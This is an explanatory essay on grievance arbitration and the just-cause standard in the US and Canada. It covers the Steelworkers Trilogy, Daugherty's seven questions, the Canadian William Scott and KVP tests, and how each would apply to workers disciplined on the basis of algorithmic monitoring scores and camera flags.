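# Grievance arbitration and just cause as a model for appeals against automated decisions at work

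## How grievance arbitration works and where automated decisions enter the workplace

A worker whom software has disciplined or dismissed may want to appeal, which raises the questions of what a fair appeal would require and whether grievance arbitration can serve as a model. Grievance arbitration is the last step in the procedure that unionised workplaces in the United States and Canada use to settle grievances, which are formal complaints that the employer has broken the union contract. A neutral person chosen jointly by the employer and the union hears the case and gives a ruling that binds both. Many of these cases are about dismissals, for which most union contracts require the employer to show just cause. Scott and Pearlstein (2024), an arbitrator and a federal mediation official, shorten this standard to "fair and reasonable under the circumstances" in *Just Cause for Discipline and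 Discharge*.

### The contract and the right to manage

Most American workers have no such protection. The US default is at-will employment, which lets either side end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. Forbidden reasons include race and union activity, but the law does not require the employer to have a good reason or to be right about the facts. If a camera in a delivery van wrongly reports that an at-will driver was holding a phone, firing the driver for it is still generally lawful. Montana is the only state whose law generally requires good cause for firing once a probation period has passed. Canada has no at-will rule, and a non-union worker fired without cause can usually claim notice or pay in its place, but can seldom get the job back.

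A union changes this by contract. Its collective agreement with the employer sets pay, conditions and the grievance procedure, and usually contains a management-rights clause, which lets the employer run the business except where the agreement limits it. A typical clause appears in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Steelworkers of America v. American Manufacturing Co* (1960). The company kept the right to direct its workforce and to "suspend, transfer, discharge or otherwise discipline any employee for cause". The listed causes included breaking company rules, insubordination and inefficiency.

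An employer could argue today that a clause like this lets it choose any monitoring software, and that a low productivity score counts as inefficiency. The worker can respond by pointing to the words "for cause", which allow an arbitrator to examine whether there was cause. The employer bears the burden of proving the disputed facts. Scott and Pearlstein add that arbitrators often apply just cause as a check on management rights even where the agreement lacks the phrase.

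### From complaint to award

A grievance usually starts as a conversation. The worker goes to a steward, a co-worker who represents the union on the shop floor, and the steward takes the complaint to the supervisor. This step works best when the supervisor chose the penalty and can explain it or take it back. When an automated system issued the penalty, the supervisor may not know the reason for it.

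If the talk fails, the union files a written grievance naming the clause at issue and the remedy it wants, often reinstatement with back pay. Deadlines are short, commonly days or a few weeks, and an arbitrator may dismiss a late grievance without considering its merits. More senior people on each side then meet, and most grievances are settled or withdrawn at this stage. The union decides whether to take the rest to arbitration. The worker normally cannot insist on it, although a US union owes everyone it represents a duty of fair representation and may not drop a case arbitrarily or in bad faith.

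The parties then need an arbitrator. They may pick someone when the case arises, agree in advance on a small panel, or set up a three-sided board. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1954) described these arrangements, which remain familiar. Parties who have nobody in mind often ask a body such as the American Arbitration Association for a list and take turns striking names until one is left.

The hearing resembles an informal trial. In a discipline case, the employer goes first because it has the burden of proof. Witnesses testify and the other side questions them. The arbitrator can admit evidence that a court would exclude and decide later how much weight to give it. The arbitrator usually issues a written decision, called the award, some weeks after the hearing. Under the American Manufacturing agreement, the award was final and could include full or partial back pay. The arbitrator had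 no power to "add to, subtract from, or modify the terms" of the contract, which is the usual limit on an arbitrator's authority.

### Why courts defer to awards

In the United States, the side that loses in arbitration mostly cannot start again in court, which makes an award worth much more than it would otherwise be. This limit comes from the Steelworkers Trilogy, three rulings that the Supreme Court issued on one day in June 1960 in cases involving the United Steelworkers union.

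American Manufacturing concerned a worker named Sparks, who had left work with an injury and settled a compensation claim on the basis that he was 25% permanently disabled. Two weeks later the union filed a grievance to get him his job back under the seniority clause. The company refused to arbitrate, and an appeals court agreed, calling the grievance "frivolous" and "patently baseless". The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that a court may decide only whether the claim, on its face, comes under the contract, and that the arbitrator decides whether it has merit.

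In Warrior & Gulf Navigation, the contract excluded "matters which are strictly a function of management" from arbitration, and the company said that this covered its decision to contract out work. The Court sent the dispute to arbitration anyway, because a judge should refuse only with "positive assurance" that the arbitration clause cannot cover the dispute. In Enterprise Wheel & Car, the employer fired a group of workers who had walked out over a colleague's firing. An arbitrator reduced the penalty to a ten-day suspension and awarded back pay for the rest of their time out of work, but the employer would not comply. The Court held that judges must enforce an award that the arbitrator drew from the agreement, even if the judges would have read the agreement differently.

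Justice Douglas, writing for the Court, treated arbitration as part of a bargain in which the union gives up the right to strike during the contract and the employer agrees to submit every grievance to arbitration. The parties had also bargained specifically for an arbitrator's judgment. *Judicial Review of Labor Arbitration Awards After the Trilogy*, a law-review note, gives the same two reasons for the policy, industrial peace and an expertise that judges lack.

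The peace argument applies fairly easily to disputes about software, but the argument from expertise is weaker there. An arbitrator with twenty years of warehouse cases has a good idea of what a fair pace of work is, but will have learned little from them about how a camera distinguishes a yawn from a cough. Perhaps nobody on either side of the dispute knows this.

The Trilogy also affects how far an employer can keep disputes about its software out of arbitration. Justice Brennan stressed in a concurring opinion that the promise to arbitrate is a contract, which the parties may make as broad or as narrow as they wish. An employer could therefore bargain for a clause that excludes decisions about monitoring tools from arbitration. After Warrior & Gulf, the exclusion would need to be specific, since a general reference to management functions is unlikely to be enough. The Canadian system is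 similar, but there labour statutes generally require collective agreements to provide for binding arbitration, and courts set aside only awards they find unreasonable.

### Two other procedures with the same name

Interest arbitration sets the terms of a contract when bargaining breaks down. It is common for police officers and firefighters, whom many US states bar from striking. An interest arbitrator could write a new rule about cameras in patrol cars, whereas a grievance arbitrator can only apply rules the parties have already made.

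Employer-imposed arbitration differs from the union kind. Many US companies require each new worker to sign a standard contract that sends any legal claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. No union negotiates the terms, and the arbitrator applies ordinary law, so an at-will worker remains at-will and cannot challenge a penalty for lack of just cause. This kind of arbitration already comes up in disputes over surveillance. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a class action that three current or former Amazon delivery drivers in Colorado filed in 2023 over AI-assisted monitoring and delivery quotas. Amazon called for arbitration and noted that the drivers work for outside delivery firms.

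### What the software does

Algorithmic management is the use of software, whether or not it uses AI, to assign, monitor, evaluate, discipline or dismiss workers. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen uses, from allocating shifts to tracking fatigue, and includes tools that only collect data about workers. Four kinds of system matter most for discipline.

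Activity monitoring records what a worker does and for how long. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), the pharmacist Lannie Duong recalls that her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments, then asked her in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient. She often worked through interpreters, which a count of minutes does not show.

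Scoring turns such records into a judgment. The simplest systems check conduct against one standard. Burger King, for example, announced in 2026 that it would put an AI chatbot called Patty into headsets to track whether cashiers say please and thank you. More complex systems combine many measures into a rating or a rank. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that some employers rank and score staff in ways the staff cannot see.

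Some penalties follow automatically from a worker's score or points total. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, identifies cancelling shifts based on performance scores as a current practice. Attendance systems that assign fixed points for each absence and a fixed penalty at each total can also be automated.

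Account deactivation means closing or suspending an app worker's account, which cuts off their access to work. Uber, for instance, sets a minimum average rating in each city, and a driver who falls below it may lose their account. US app companies generally classify their workers as independent contractors, who have no right to bargain collectively under federal labour law. A deactivated driver therefore usually has no collective agreement, no steward and no way to file a grievance.

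The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) (2025) finds that most current systems assist human managers and do not fully automate decisions. Often the system flags that a worker has probably broken a rule or missed a standard, and a manager then acts on the flag. If in practice the manager only passes the flag on, the decision is still automated, even if the manager signs it. In an arbitration, how much the manager decided is a question of fact that witnesses can answer under questioning.

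### How common the systems are

The best evidence for the United States comes from surveys of workers. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a 2024 survey of 1,273 workers in which 69% said their employer monitored them electronically in some way. In the same survey, 37% reported productivity monitoring, and 40% said they received schedules or tasks at least partly from automated systems. An early 2025 survey of 18,429 adults covered only technology that monitors work performance. About 42% of employees reported at least a little of it, and another 17% were not sure.

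Managers report higher rates of use. In the OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, 90% of those in the United States said that their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, highlights the widest gap, which is in monitoring workers' conversations and communications. In the US, 55% of firms do this, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan.

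Estimates of how common algorithmic management is in the EU vary. EPRS cites a 2024 survey in which it affected 42.3% of EU workers, and another in which only 14.5% of firms used it. The surveys are worded differently, and one counts workers while the other counts firms. The Joint Research Centre asked about specific practices instead, so its results are easier to interpret. It found that systems automatically track the working hours of 37% of EU workers, set the schedules of 24% and allocate the tasks of 21%. Tracking is more intensive in app work. In *Algorithmic control*, by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, three-quarters of the online platform workers who took part reported constant time tracking.

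Headline rates of 70% or 90% are a poor measure of automated discipline because they include time clocks and shift planners. A closer measure is the 14% of managers across the six OECD countries who said their firms used tools to sanction poor performance, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance. Even the 14% may leave out cases where a monitoring tool supplies the evidence and a manager picks the penalty. Among managers who use the tools, 28% said accountability was unclear when a decision is wrong, and 27% could not follow the logic of the tool's decisions or recommendations, which would make them poor witnesses for the employer in arbitration.

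### How little case law there is

Only some union contracts specifically address these tools. Equitable Growth also reports that 38% of 1,634 US union members surveyed in early 2025 said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance. Notice requirements were the most common, and rights to access the collected data were the rarest. More than 40% did not know what their contract contained, so the true share could be much higher. Even if a contract doesn't mention AI, a worker can grieve a software-driven dismissal under an ordinary just-cause clause.

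Yet few such cases have reached a published award. Lancaster House's *42nd Annual Labour Arbitration and Policy Conference* (2024), held in Calgary that June, included a session on AI planned around "the lack of Canadian arbitration decisions" on its use to select and manage employees. Without a real case to discuss, the panel argued over an invented dispute between a school district and its teachers' union, with facts from a US court decision.

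The Canadian rulings on the reading list were about older technology. One arbitrator accepted a biometric attendance system at a sawmill, and another allowed an elevator company to use GPS to check that employees were near the worksite during working hours. A third rejected a timesheet app that required daily selfies and location tracking on employees' own phones. These disputes were about whether the employer could collect the data, so they leave open what it may do to a worker based on that data.

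The first awards on AI came in 2025. A Canadian award involving the bus operator Coach Canada bears on evidence produced by machines, and an American award involving the news publisher POLITICO bears on notice before an employer brings in AI tools. There may be others, since arbitration is private and many US awards are never published.

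## What "just cause" means

Union contracts that require just cause rarely define it. Cooper, Bognanno and Befort (2008), in *How and Why Labor Arbitrators Decide Discipline and Discharge Cases*, cite a 1995 survey in which 92% of US agreements required cause for discipline. Some contracts say "proper cause" or just "cause", and arbitrators seldom treat the difference as important. Dunsford (1989), in *Arbitral Discretion*, found almost no discussion of what "just cause" means in the early records of the National Academy of Arbitrators, and arbitrators applied the phrase case by case.

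Harry Platt was one arbitrator who did define just cause, in a 1947 award. He thought the best an arbitrator could do was decide what reasonable people, aware of the habits of industrial life and the community's standards of fair dealing, ought to have done in the same circumstances. Dunsford thinks this may be as good a definition as any offered since.

Platt's definition is very open, but it leaves arbitrators less freedom in practice. Dunsford points out that employers and unions rarely disagree about whether a type of conduct deserves discipline. Both accept that workers should turn up and not steal. They argue about whether the worker broke the rule, whether the employer skipped a step and whether the penalty was too harsh. Monitoring software could weaken this shared understanding, because it lets employers penalise things that nobody used to count, such as leaving "please" out of a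 greeting.

### Enterprise Wire and the seven questions

The best-known attempt to turn the standard into a list comes from *Enterprise Wire Co* (Daugherty, 1966), an arbitration award on a worker's dismissal. Carroll Daugherty, the arbitrator, was also a labour economist at Northwestern University. The award is unrelated to *Enterprise Wheel & Car*, the 1960 Supreme Court case.

X cleaned coils of wire rod in an acid tank on the second shift. Each set of coils had a cardboard tag showing the wire's details and the number of the machine it was going to next. X had to put the tag back after cleaning. Missing tags caused delays, extra costs and unhappy customers.

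The company hired X in April 1965 and dismissed him that October over his absences and his tagging of coils. Before the dismissal, a foreman spoke to him about his absences, and the company twice suspended him for a day for missing work without calling in. The second time, it also put him on probation and promised further action at the next warning. In his last week, three managers spoke to him about tags. On the final evening, one of them said he would have to fire X if the coils had no identification the next morning.

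The contract required "proper cause" without defining it, so Daugherty supplied his own standards in an appendix. This appendix, Daugherty's *Test Applicable For Learning Whether Employer Had Just And Proper Cause* (1966), contains seven questions, which in paraphrase are:

1. Did the company warn the worker that the conduct could lead to discipline?
2. Did the rule reasonably relate to running the business safely and efficiently, and to what the company could properly expect of the worker?
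3. Did the company try to find out, before it imposed the penalty, whether the worker had broken the rule?
4. Did it investigate fairly and objectively?
5. Did the investigation produce substantial evidence of guilt?
6. Has the company applied its rules and penalties evenly to all workers?
7. Did the penalty reasonably fit the seriousness of the proven offence and the worker's record?

A single "no" normally means that the employer lacked just cause, but Daugherty allowed for exceptions. If the "no" is weak and the "yes" answers are strong, the arbitrator may penalise both sides, for instance by reinstating the worker without back pay. The employer also need not always have given a warning, since any worker should know that theft or turning up drunk is a serious offence.

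Daugherty answered "yes" to all seven questions for X, though not always firmly. The company admitted that someone might have removed the tags after X went home, but it had not questioned the people who moved the coils. Daugherty's answer on the investigation was a "moderate" yes.

The fifth question was crucial. Managers testified that some coils had lacked tags or machine numbers on three mornings, and that X had admitted to tagging only "most" of them. X denied saying so and swore he had tagged them all. The foreman's spot checks on those evenings had found nothing wrong, but they stopped an hour before the shift ended, and nobody looked again until morning. Daugherty said he had no means of settling who was right. He asked instead whether the plant manager, who made the decision, had reasonable grounds for believing his subordinates. He found that the manager did and denied the grievance.

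A similar dispute could arise over an automated flag. Suppose a camera in a van flags the driver for holding a phone, and the driver denies it. An arbitrator who followed Daugherty would ask whether the manager had reasonable grounds for trusting the camera, while one who decided the facts afresh would ask whether the driver was holding a phone. If the camera is usually right, the employer could win on the first approach even if the camera was wrong about this driver.

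### The dispute over the list

Dunsford called the seven questions "misleading in substance and distracting in application", mainly because of where they came from. Daugherty developed them as a referee for the National Railroad Adjustment Board, which heard railway workers' grievances. A referee there heard no witnesses and never met the worker. Representatives of the two sides argued over a record from management's own investigation, so it made sense to insist that the investigation had been fair. Elsewhere in the private sector, the arbitrator holds a new hearing, listens to the witnesses and finds the facts.

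The third, fourth and fifth of the seven questions concern the employer's investigation. Dunsford agreed that employers should investigate before imposing a penalty, but he denied Daugherty's claim that arbitrators in general would overturn a penalty because the employer had not done so. Arbitrators differed widely on this, and many asked how much the omission had harmed the worker.

Dunsford also thought that an arbitrator who works through a fixed list may spend time on matters that neither side has raised. Although the list looks strict on employers, Daugherty gave them a good deal of deference. He saw the employer as a trial court and the arbitrator as a court of appeal, which should step in only if management had abused its discretion.

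Two practising lawyers replied to Dunsford. Donald Cohen, who represented unions, defended the questions as guidance for a decision that arbitrators must ultimately make by instinct. He agreed with dropping any part of the doctrine that limited arbitrators to affirming or reversing the employer's decision. He compared the employer to the police and prosecutor, and the arbitrator to the first judge to hear the case. He also argued that workers build up rights in their jobs over time, so a 20-year employee with attendance problems deserves more flexibility than one who started six months ago.

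Robert Mignin, who spoke for management, thought that arbitrators had no discretion in discipline cases. To him, just cause required only a good-faith business reason, and a penalty should stand unless it was arbitrary, capricious or discriminatory, however harsh the arbitrator found it. He thought that only the employer could judge what its business needed. A hospital, for example, may fire someone for stealing an item worth pennies where a factory would not. His reading would make most automated dismissals easy to defend, since nearly any productivity threshold has a business reason. It also poorly describes what arbitrators do. In the Minnesota awards that Cooper and colleagues studied, arbitrators upheld some discipline but reduced the penalty in 29% of rulings.

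In the same study, Cooper and colleagues coded 2,055 discipline awards issued in the state between 1982 and 2005 and found that arbitrators explicitly used the seven questions in 8.56% of them. Even when an award noted that a party had relied on the questions, the arbitrator adopted them only 35% of the time. Members of the National Academy, who tend to be more experienced, used them about half as often as non-members.

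*The Conventional Wisdom of Discharge Arbitration Outcomes and Remedies* (Bognanno, Booth and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,432 dismissal awards from Minnesota and found that using the seven questions had no statistically significant effect on outcomes. Employers won outright in 57% of the cases where the arbitrator used them, compared with 52% of all cases. Minnesota may not be typical, but nobody has a national sample of unpublished awards.

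Arbitrators can reject Daugherty's list and still consider the factors on it. Bognanno and colleagues also describe a 2009 study by Dilts and Moore, which applied machine learning to 256 published awards and concluded that arbitrators had applied some or all of Daugherty's standards in the vast majority of them. The list is also still used for teaching and cited as an authority. The Massachusetts Bar Association's *due process requirements in the unionized workplace*, for example, cites it for the duty to investigate before disciplining anyone.

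### Schwartz's alternative

Robert Schwartz, a union attorney, thinks the list leads unions to take hopeless cases to arbitration. In Labor Notes' *Time to Update the Union Handbook on ‘Just Cause’*, he objects that the list leaves out progressive discipline (penalties that rise in steps) and mitigating circumstances such as provocation or poor training. The objection about mitigating circumstances is a little unfair, since the seventh question covers the worker's record and Daugherty tells the employer in his notes to look for a possible justification.

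Labor Notes' *Using 'Just Cause' to Defend Against Unfair Discipline* sets out seven principles on which Schwartz found wide agreement among arbitrators after reviewing more than 15,000 awards. The employer must have made the rule and its penalties known, and must have enforced the rule recently. It must hear the worker's side before it decides, act promptly, state the charge precisely, and never raise the penalty afterwards. It needs substantial and credible evidence. It must treat workers who commit the same offence essentially alike, unless there is a valid reason to distinguish them. Unless the misconduct is egregious, the employer must first impose a lesser penalty that gives the worker a chance to improve. The penalty must be proportionate to the offence after the arbitrator has taken account of any mitigating or aggravating circumstances.

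Schwartz wrote his principles to help union advocates win cases. He drops Daugherty's question about reasonable rules, because almost any rule relates to efficiency. He also reduces the investigation to an interview or a hearing. He could find no published award that reinstated a dismissed worker simply because the employer's investigation was insufficient. A weak investigation can still help defeat an employer's case. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) describes how an arbitrator overturned a Kaiser Permanente pharmacy technician's dismissal after the union showed that the inquiry was inadequate, that it relied mainly on hearsay from unnamed people, and that the technician never learned the details of the charges.

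### The Canadian tests

Canadian arbitrators use a shorter formula, from the British Columbia Labour Relations Board's *William Scott & Co. v. C.F.A.W., Local P-162* (1976). They ask whether the worker gave just and reasonable cause for some form of discipline; if so, whether dismissal was excessive in all the circumstances; and if it was, what penalty would be just instead. The second question requires most of the judgement, and the board told arbitrators to consider how serious the offence was, whether it was premeditated or a momentary lapse, the worker's service and record, whether milder discipline had already failed, and whether the employer had treated others the same way.

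The case concerned a Mrs Martelli, who worked for a government-owned poultry processor. She phoned a newspaper to complain about inefficiency at the plant while farm groups were attacking the company over a backlog. The arbitrators who heard her grievance found that she had acted out of spite. They also noted that less than five months before the call, an earlier panel had reinstated her after a previous dismissal and imposed a one-year suspension instead. They upheld the new dismissal.

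The Labour Relations Board let that award stand but criticised its reasoning. The arbitrators had first decided that the phone call was cause for dismissal, then considered her motive and record only as possible grounds for mercy. The board held that her motive and record bear on whether the dismissal was just in the first place. It quoted Justice Laskin, who had said in an earlier case that there are "no fixed consequences for specified types of misconduct".

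Laskin's principle still has force, and it is hard to reconcile with any system that attaches a fixed penalty to a flag. *A Cautionary Tale*, by the Canadian law firm Mathews Dinsdale, describes an Alberta arbitrator who used the three questions to rule on a July 2024 dismissal. Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Zero tolerance’ does not mean automatic firing* covers a Nova Scotia case in which an arbitrator reinstated a forklift operator in March 2026. The employer had fired the operator for failing to report damage to warehouse racks, skipping the progressive discipline that its contract promised.

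All of this assumes that the worker did something wrong. Someone who tries hard and still cannot do the job has committed no misconduct, and in such cases Canadian arbitrators use a stricter test from a 1982 award about a hospital. *Edith Cavell* (2021), a guide for stewards from the British Columbia Nurses' Union, sets out the test's five criteria. The employer must define the level of performance it requires and show that it told the worker what that was. It must give reasonable supervision and instruction, and a fair chance to meet the standard. It must show that the worker is unable to do the job and that it made reasonable efforts to find other work within the worker's abilities. It must also have warned the worker that failure could mean dismissal.

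A productivity score does not show which of the two tests applies. A warehouse worker who reaches 80% of a target may be slacking, injured or slow. An employer that dismisses people on scores alone has therefore not determined what it would have to prove. Canadian HR Reporter's *Fired over productivity targets, 30-year warehouse worker back at work* describes an April 2026 case in which a British Columbia arbitrator substituted a two-day suspension for the dismissal of a man who had repeatedly missed a 95% standard.

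### A checklist or one judgement

These tests differ in content, but the deeper disagreement is over whether just cause is a checklist or a single judgement about what was reasonable. If it is a checklist, each item is a necessary condition, and failing one is normally enough to lose. If it is a single judgement, a strong point on one side can outweigh a weak point on the other.

Another of Daugherty's awards, Grief Bros. Cooperage (1964), shows why the choice matters. As Dunsford recounts it, the worker's job was to tap metal tops onto fibre drums with a wooden mallet, and he already had several oral warnings and two suspensions. A foreman noticed that heavy blows had damaged two of the tops, saw the man kick a drum, and fired him on the spot. Later, in the office, the foreman manhandled him.

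The employer loses under the checklist because nobody investigated before the dismissal, so Daugherty answered "no" to the third, fourth and fifth questions. He accepted that the worker's record would otherwise have justified dismissal, and that the worker may have been "guilty as hell", but gave him his job back. Schwartz's principles lead to the same result, because nobody heard the worker's side before the foreman fired him.

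An overall judgement could easily go the other way. Under the Canadian questions, the damaged tops and the kick are cause for some discipline. The damage was small, but the man had a bad record and milder penalties had not worked. The lack of a hearing counts against the employer but does not settle the matter. One arbitrator might ask what the man would have said at a hearing and, if he had no explanation, decide that the omission did him little harm. Another might decide that nobody should lose a job over two lids and a drum. Both would be applying the standard properly, which is the main drawback of leaving it so open.

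Daugherty did not keep strictly to his own list either. He reinstated the man without back pay, in effect suspending him for four months. Dunsford found this odd, since Daugherty had just held that the company could not discipline anyone without an investigation. Daugherty seems to have returned to an overall judgement when he chose the remedy.

Software can flag thousands of workers for possible dismissal, and only a few of their cases will ever reach an arbitrator. Under the checklist, an employer loses if nobody spoke to the worker, so it has a reason to speak to all of them, an advantage that did not matter much in Grief Bros. If arbitrators instead make an overall judgement, the employer can skip the conversation and hope that the worker had nothing useful to say. The checklist works less well when the worker did break the rule but has an excuse that the list doesn't cover, because the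 arbitrator then needs the freedom to weigh everything.

### Which of them software could apply

In 1972 Daugherty published a later version of his questions, which Dunsford reprints. In it, he wrote that nobody could develop a formula for feeding the facts into a "computer" and getting the correct answer, and that nothing could replace sound human judgement.

Parts of his list are nevertheless easy to automate. A program can check whether the company sent the worker the rule, when it gave earlier warnings, whether anyone recorded an interview, and what penalties other workers received for the same conduct. The results depend on the accuracy of the records. Mathews Dinsdale's *Reinstatement After 21 Years* describes a hospital that dismissed a nurse after she had moved through the stages of its attendance programme. The hospital had never told her that it had relaunched the programme, and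 it may have miscounted her absences, in which case software using the same count would have repeated the error.

An automated checklist is safer for blocking dismissals than for approving them. If there is no record of an interview, the program can block the dismissal until someone holds one, and a mistake causes only a short delay. Even if every box is ticked, the employer still has to show that the rule was reasonable, the investigation was fair and the penalty fits the offence, because the ticked boxes don't prove any of these.

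A language model can now read a whole case file and give a reasoned opinion on what a fair employer would have done, so Platt's broad question no longer seems as clearly beyond software as it once did. But arbitrators' freedom to judge is limited, as Dunsford points out, by the need to remain acceptable to both sides if they want to keep getting work. An employer's own software has no such limit. A model can also use only what is in the file. The pharmacist Lannie Duong's appointments ran long because she often worked through interpreters, and a model could allow for that only if somebody had asked her and written down the answer.

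## Notice and reasonable rules

Daugherty's first question and Schwartz's first principle both concern notice. The employer must have told the worker, before the conduct, what the rule is and that breaking it can lead to discipline. A worker may know that the company dislikes something without knowing that they could be dismissed for it.

Daugherty allowed employers to give notice orally or in print, as long as it reached the worker. The wire company gave every employee a booklet that listed offences such as "unsatisfactory performance of duties" and explained that a third written notice within twelve months meant suspension or discharge. Daugherty gave weight to the booklet, but found that managers had given X much more specific notice in person. Even so, the notice about tags was weak. Neither foreman mentioned discipline when he raised the subject, and another arbitrator might have thought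 that the final evening's warning came too late to give X a chance to improve.

Many employers now give notice through a handbook line about "monitoring technology" or a screen that workers must tap before they can start a shift. The tap proves that the message arrived, but not that it contained anything useful to the worker.

Daugherty's exception for obviously serious offences, in which he included insubordination, depends on what the employee did, so it still applies when a machine detects the offence. If a warehouse camera films someone stealing, the employer need not show that it had a written rule against theft. But the employer would have to warn employees that a score of 84 is grounds for dismissal, because they would not otherwise know.

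### Rules that nobody enforces

Under the doctrine of lax enforcement, an employer can also lose the ability to discipline workers under a rule by ignoring breaches of it. If supervisors have overlooked a breach for years, workers may reasonably conclude that the rule no longer matters, and an arbitrator is unlikely to uphold the firing of the next person who breaks it. Daugherty would let the employer start enforcing the rule strictly once it has told all employees that it intends to.

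Some employers have tried to contract out of the doctrine. In the Texas case *Couey v. Arrow Coach Lines, Inc.* (1956), the collective agreement provided that failing to enforce a rule "at any time" did not waive it, and the union agreed that it had "full notice" of the company's rules. An arbitrator cannot rewrite the contract and would have to accept that such a clause keeps the rule in force. The union could still argue that firing someone without warning is too harsh a penalty for something supervisors had long allowed.

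Monitoring software makes this doctrine matter more. Suppose a delivery company has always banned speeding, but supervisors have never enforced the rule against drivers going five miles an hour over the limit. The company then installs a tracker that records every instance. It could argue that it never tolerated speeding it couldn't see. That argument is fair if supervisors really couldn't see the speeding, but weak if they rode along and said nothing. In either case, the company could easily warn drivers beforehand that the tracker will count every instance.

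The software's log can also be good evidence of lax enforcement by the employer, for example if the system has produced 400 seat-belt flags in a year and nobody has followed up on any of them. A union that suspects this should ask for the whole log, not only the entries about the worker it represents.

### When a rule is reasonable

Daugherty's second question asks whether the rule reasonably relates to the business, because a worker can have full notice of a bad rule. A worker who thinks a rule is unreasonable must normally obey it and file a grievance. Daugherty excused disobedience only where the worker sincerely felt that obeying would seriously and immediately endanger their safety or integrity. A driver who can meet a delivery target only by speeding might qualify for this exception, but one who merely finds the target exhausting would have to keep trying to meet it while the grievance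 goes forward.

Canadian arbitrators have a more detailed test for rules that an employer makes alone. It comes from a 1965 Ontario award involving a company called KVP and the Lumber and Sawmill Workers' Union. BCNU's *KVP Principles* (2021) sets out six conditions, which in paraphrase are:

1. The rule does not conflict with the collective agreement.
2. It is reasonable, for example because there is a valid operational reason for it.
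3. It is clear and unequivocal.
4. The employer brought it to the workers' attention before acting on it.
5. The employer told workers that breaking it could lead to discipline, if it means to discipline them on that basis.
6. The employer has enforced it consistently since introducing it.

The test does not cover rules that the union has agreed to. If the collective agreement sets a penalty for a breach, arbitrators will apply it. This gives an employer a strong reason to get its scoring system written into the contract. A union that signs a schedule of scores and penalties, perhaps in return for a pay rise, may give up most of its chance to challenge the system as unreasonable later.

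The Supreme Court of Canada's *Irving Pulp & Paper Ltd. v. CEP, Local 30* (2013) shows how strict the second condition can be. Irving ran a paper mill in New Brunswick, and the union accepted that the mill was dangerous. The collective agreement did not mention alcohol testing, but Irving used its management rights to impose random breath tests on a percentage of the workers in safety-sensitive jobs, with discipline up to dismissal for those who failed. The union filed a grievance about the policy without waiting for someone to fail a test. The arbitration board weighed safety against privacy and held that Irving needed evidence of an alcohol problem at the mill.

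Two lower courts sided with Irving, but the Supreme Court restored the board's decision six to three. The majority reasoned that an employer normally needs a specific ground, such as signs of impairment, to test one worker, so it should need at least as strong a ground to test people at random. The dissenting judges agreed that the employer must show some factual basis for such a rule, but thought the board had demanded too much by requiring a "serious" problem linked to actual incidents. Under the ruling, as quoted in Law Times' *Rule or policy unilaterally imposed must be consistent with collective agreement*, employers may not "promulgate unreasonable rules and then punish employees who infringe them".

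The same weighing of interests applies outside safety. In *Association of Justice Counsel v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2017), the employer of government lawyers in Quebec made them cover standby shifts and stopped paying them for the time unless they were called in to work. An adjudicator found the directive unreasonable and unfair. Lawyers for Employers' *Policy on Mandatory Standby Shifts was Unreasonable and Unfair* explains that the Supreme Court of Canada upheld this decision and described the factors to consider, including the nature of the employer's interests and whether it could have used less intrusive means.

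Like the random alcohol tests in Irving, a driver-facing camera checks workers whom the employer has no reason to suspect. It doesn't require a breath sample, but it runs all day. A trucking firm with a history of distracted-driving crashes could probably meet the standard in Irving. Burger King's politeness-tracking headsets would be harder to defend in a unionised Canadian restaurant. Politeness is a legitimate business interest and would easily satisfy Daugherty's question, but a manager near the counter could check it without recording every conversation.

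### What a worker must know about a score

Most of the older cases concerned conduct that can be described in a sentence. A score combines many pieces of conduct into one number, and a worker may know very little about how. Four facts matter for notice: that the score exists, what goes into it, what level is too low, and what happens to a worker who scores below it.

Notice of the penalty requires telling workers both the score threshold and the consequence of falling below it. An employer that tells drivers it "may consider" safety scores has not told them that a score under 85 leads to a written warning. At a minimum, workers also need to know that the score exists, since they can't try to meet a standard they have never heard of. Seattle now requires app companies to put their deactivation policies for workers in writing.

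The difficult part of giving notice is explaining the inputs to a score. A rule such as "keep your score above 85" fails the KVP requirement of clarity, even if the employer has told everyone about it, because a driver who has 82 cannot tell from the rule what to do differently. The worker needs to know what raises and lowers the score, and roughly by how much. A statement such as "Each time you brake harder than this, you lose about three points" is enough, and the employer does not have to hand over the source code or every weight.

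Some systems cannot meet even this modest requirement. If a company disciplines the lowest-ranked 5% each month, the threshold depends on how everyone else performs, so no worker can know in advance what level is safe. This also conflicts with the Canadian test for poor performance, under which the employer must define the level it requires. Managers who use a model trained on thousands of hours of video may not know what it responds to, in which case they cannot give workers notice of it.

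A simpler option is for the employer to discipline drivers for their conduct, not their score. Managers can use a low score to decide whose driving to review. If they find that a driver was holding a phone, they can charge the driver with that, under a rule that any driver can understand and the company can easily announce.

### When the model changes

When a software vendor updates its model, a worker's score can change even if the work stays the same. Suppose a camera system starts each driver at 100 and deducts three points for every hard-braking event per 100 miles, counting an event whenever the van slows by more than 9 miles an hour in a second. A driver with four events per 100 miles scores 88, above the warning level of 85. An update then lowers the limit to 7 miles an hour in a second. The same driving now produces six events and a score of 82, and the driver gets a warning.

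For the driver, the rule changed from not braking harder than 9 to not braking harder than 7. The employer can point out that the wording was always to stay above 85 and that the driver knew it, but the driver now had to brake more gently to comply. If this counts as a new rule, the KVP conditions require the employer to announce it before acting on it. If it counts as stricter enforcement of the same rule, the employer still had to announce the change first, because it had accepted braking at 8 for as long as the old version was running. The driver should win the grievance on either reading.

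An update needs new notice when it changes what counts as acceptable work. A new version that only gets better at spotting phones needs no announcement, because drivers already knew that they must not hold one, and the company was not tolerating the phone use its camera missed.

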